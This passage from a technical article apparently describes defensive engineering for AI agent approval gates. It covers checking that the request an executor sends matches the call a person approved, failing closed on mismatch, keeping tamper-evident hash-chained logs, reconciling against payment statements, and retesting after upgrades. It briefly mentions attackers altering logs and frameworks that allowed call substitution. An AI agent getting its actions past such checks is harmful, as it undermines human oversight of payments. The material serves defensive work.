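Tests run against the forms that somebody thought of and the versions installed that day. In production, the pipeline can make the central comparison on every call. The gate logs the call it checked, the executor logs the request it is about to send, and a small program compares them:

```json
{
  "call_id": "c-481",
  "checked":  {"order": "B3", "amount": "9500.00", "currency": "USD"},
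  "outgoing": {"order": "B3", "amount": "9500.00", "currency": "GBP"},
  "decision": "run without asking",
  "versions": {"schema": "14", "refund_tool": "3.2", "json_library": "5.1"},
  "result": "refused: currency differs"
}
```

The program has to compare the two versions before sending the request, while it can still refuse. If they differ, or if the comparison throws an error, the executor should fail closed and alert somebody. It shouldn't silently change one version to match the other, because the program can't determine which one the person meant to approve.

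The test has to capture the outgoing version at the last step before the effect. For example, Cursor's log of a file that a hook rewrote showed text that Cursor never saved. Logging at the start also matters. Wang recorded every tool call before Claude Code decided whether to allow it, so the log included calls that Claude Code later denied.

An attacker who can change what runs may also try to change the log. ASU links each log entry to the one before it and protects the chain with a secret key, so nobody without the key can change earlier entries unnoticed. To keep passwords and customer data out of the log, the program can compare the full values in memory and log sensitive ones only as keyed digests.

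The wholesaler also has to match its approvals against the payment company's statement, perhaps once a day, because comparing the two versions can't show what happens after the request leaves. This check comes too late to stop a wrong refund, but it can reveal a default that the payment company applied or a payment that bypassed the gate.

The agreement tests should run again whenever the model, the strict mode setting, a schema, a parsing library, the agent framework or a tool changes. Even a new model may send `null` where the old one left a field out. A fix listed in the release notes doesn't mean that other bugs are fixed too. For example, Agno's newest release stopped repeated execution but still allowed substitution.

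An upgrade can also arrive while calls are waiting for approval, so the test suite should keep a few pending calls saved by the old version and resume them with the new one. Each should either produce the payment the person approved or stop and ask for approval again. Running the tests on a schedule is also useful, because an outside service can change its defaults without publishing a new version.
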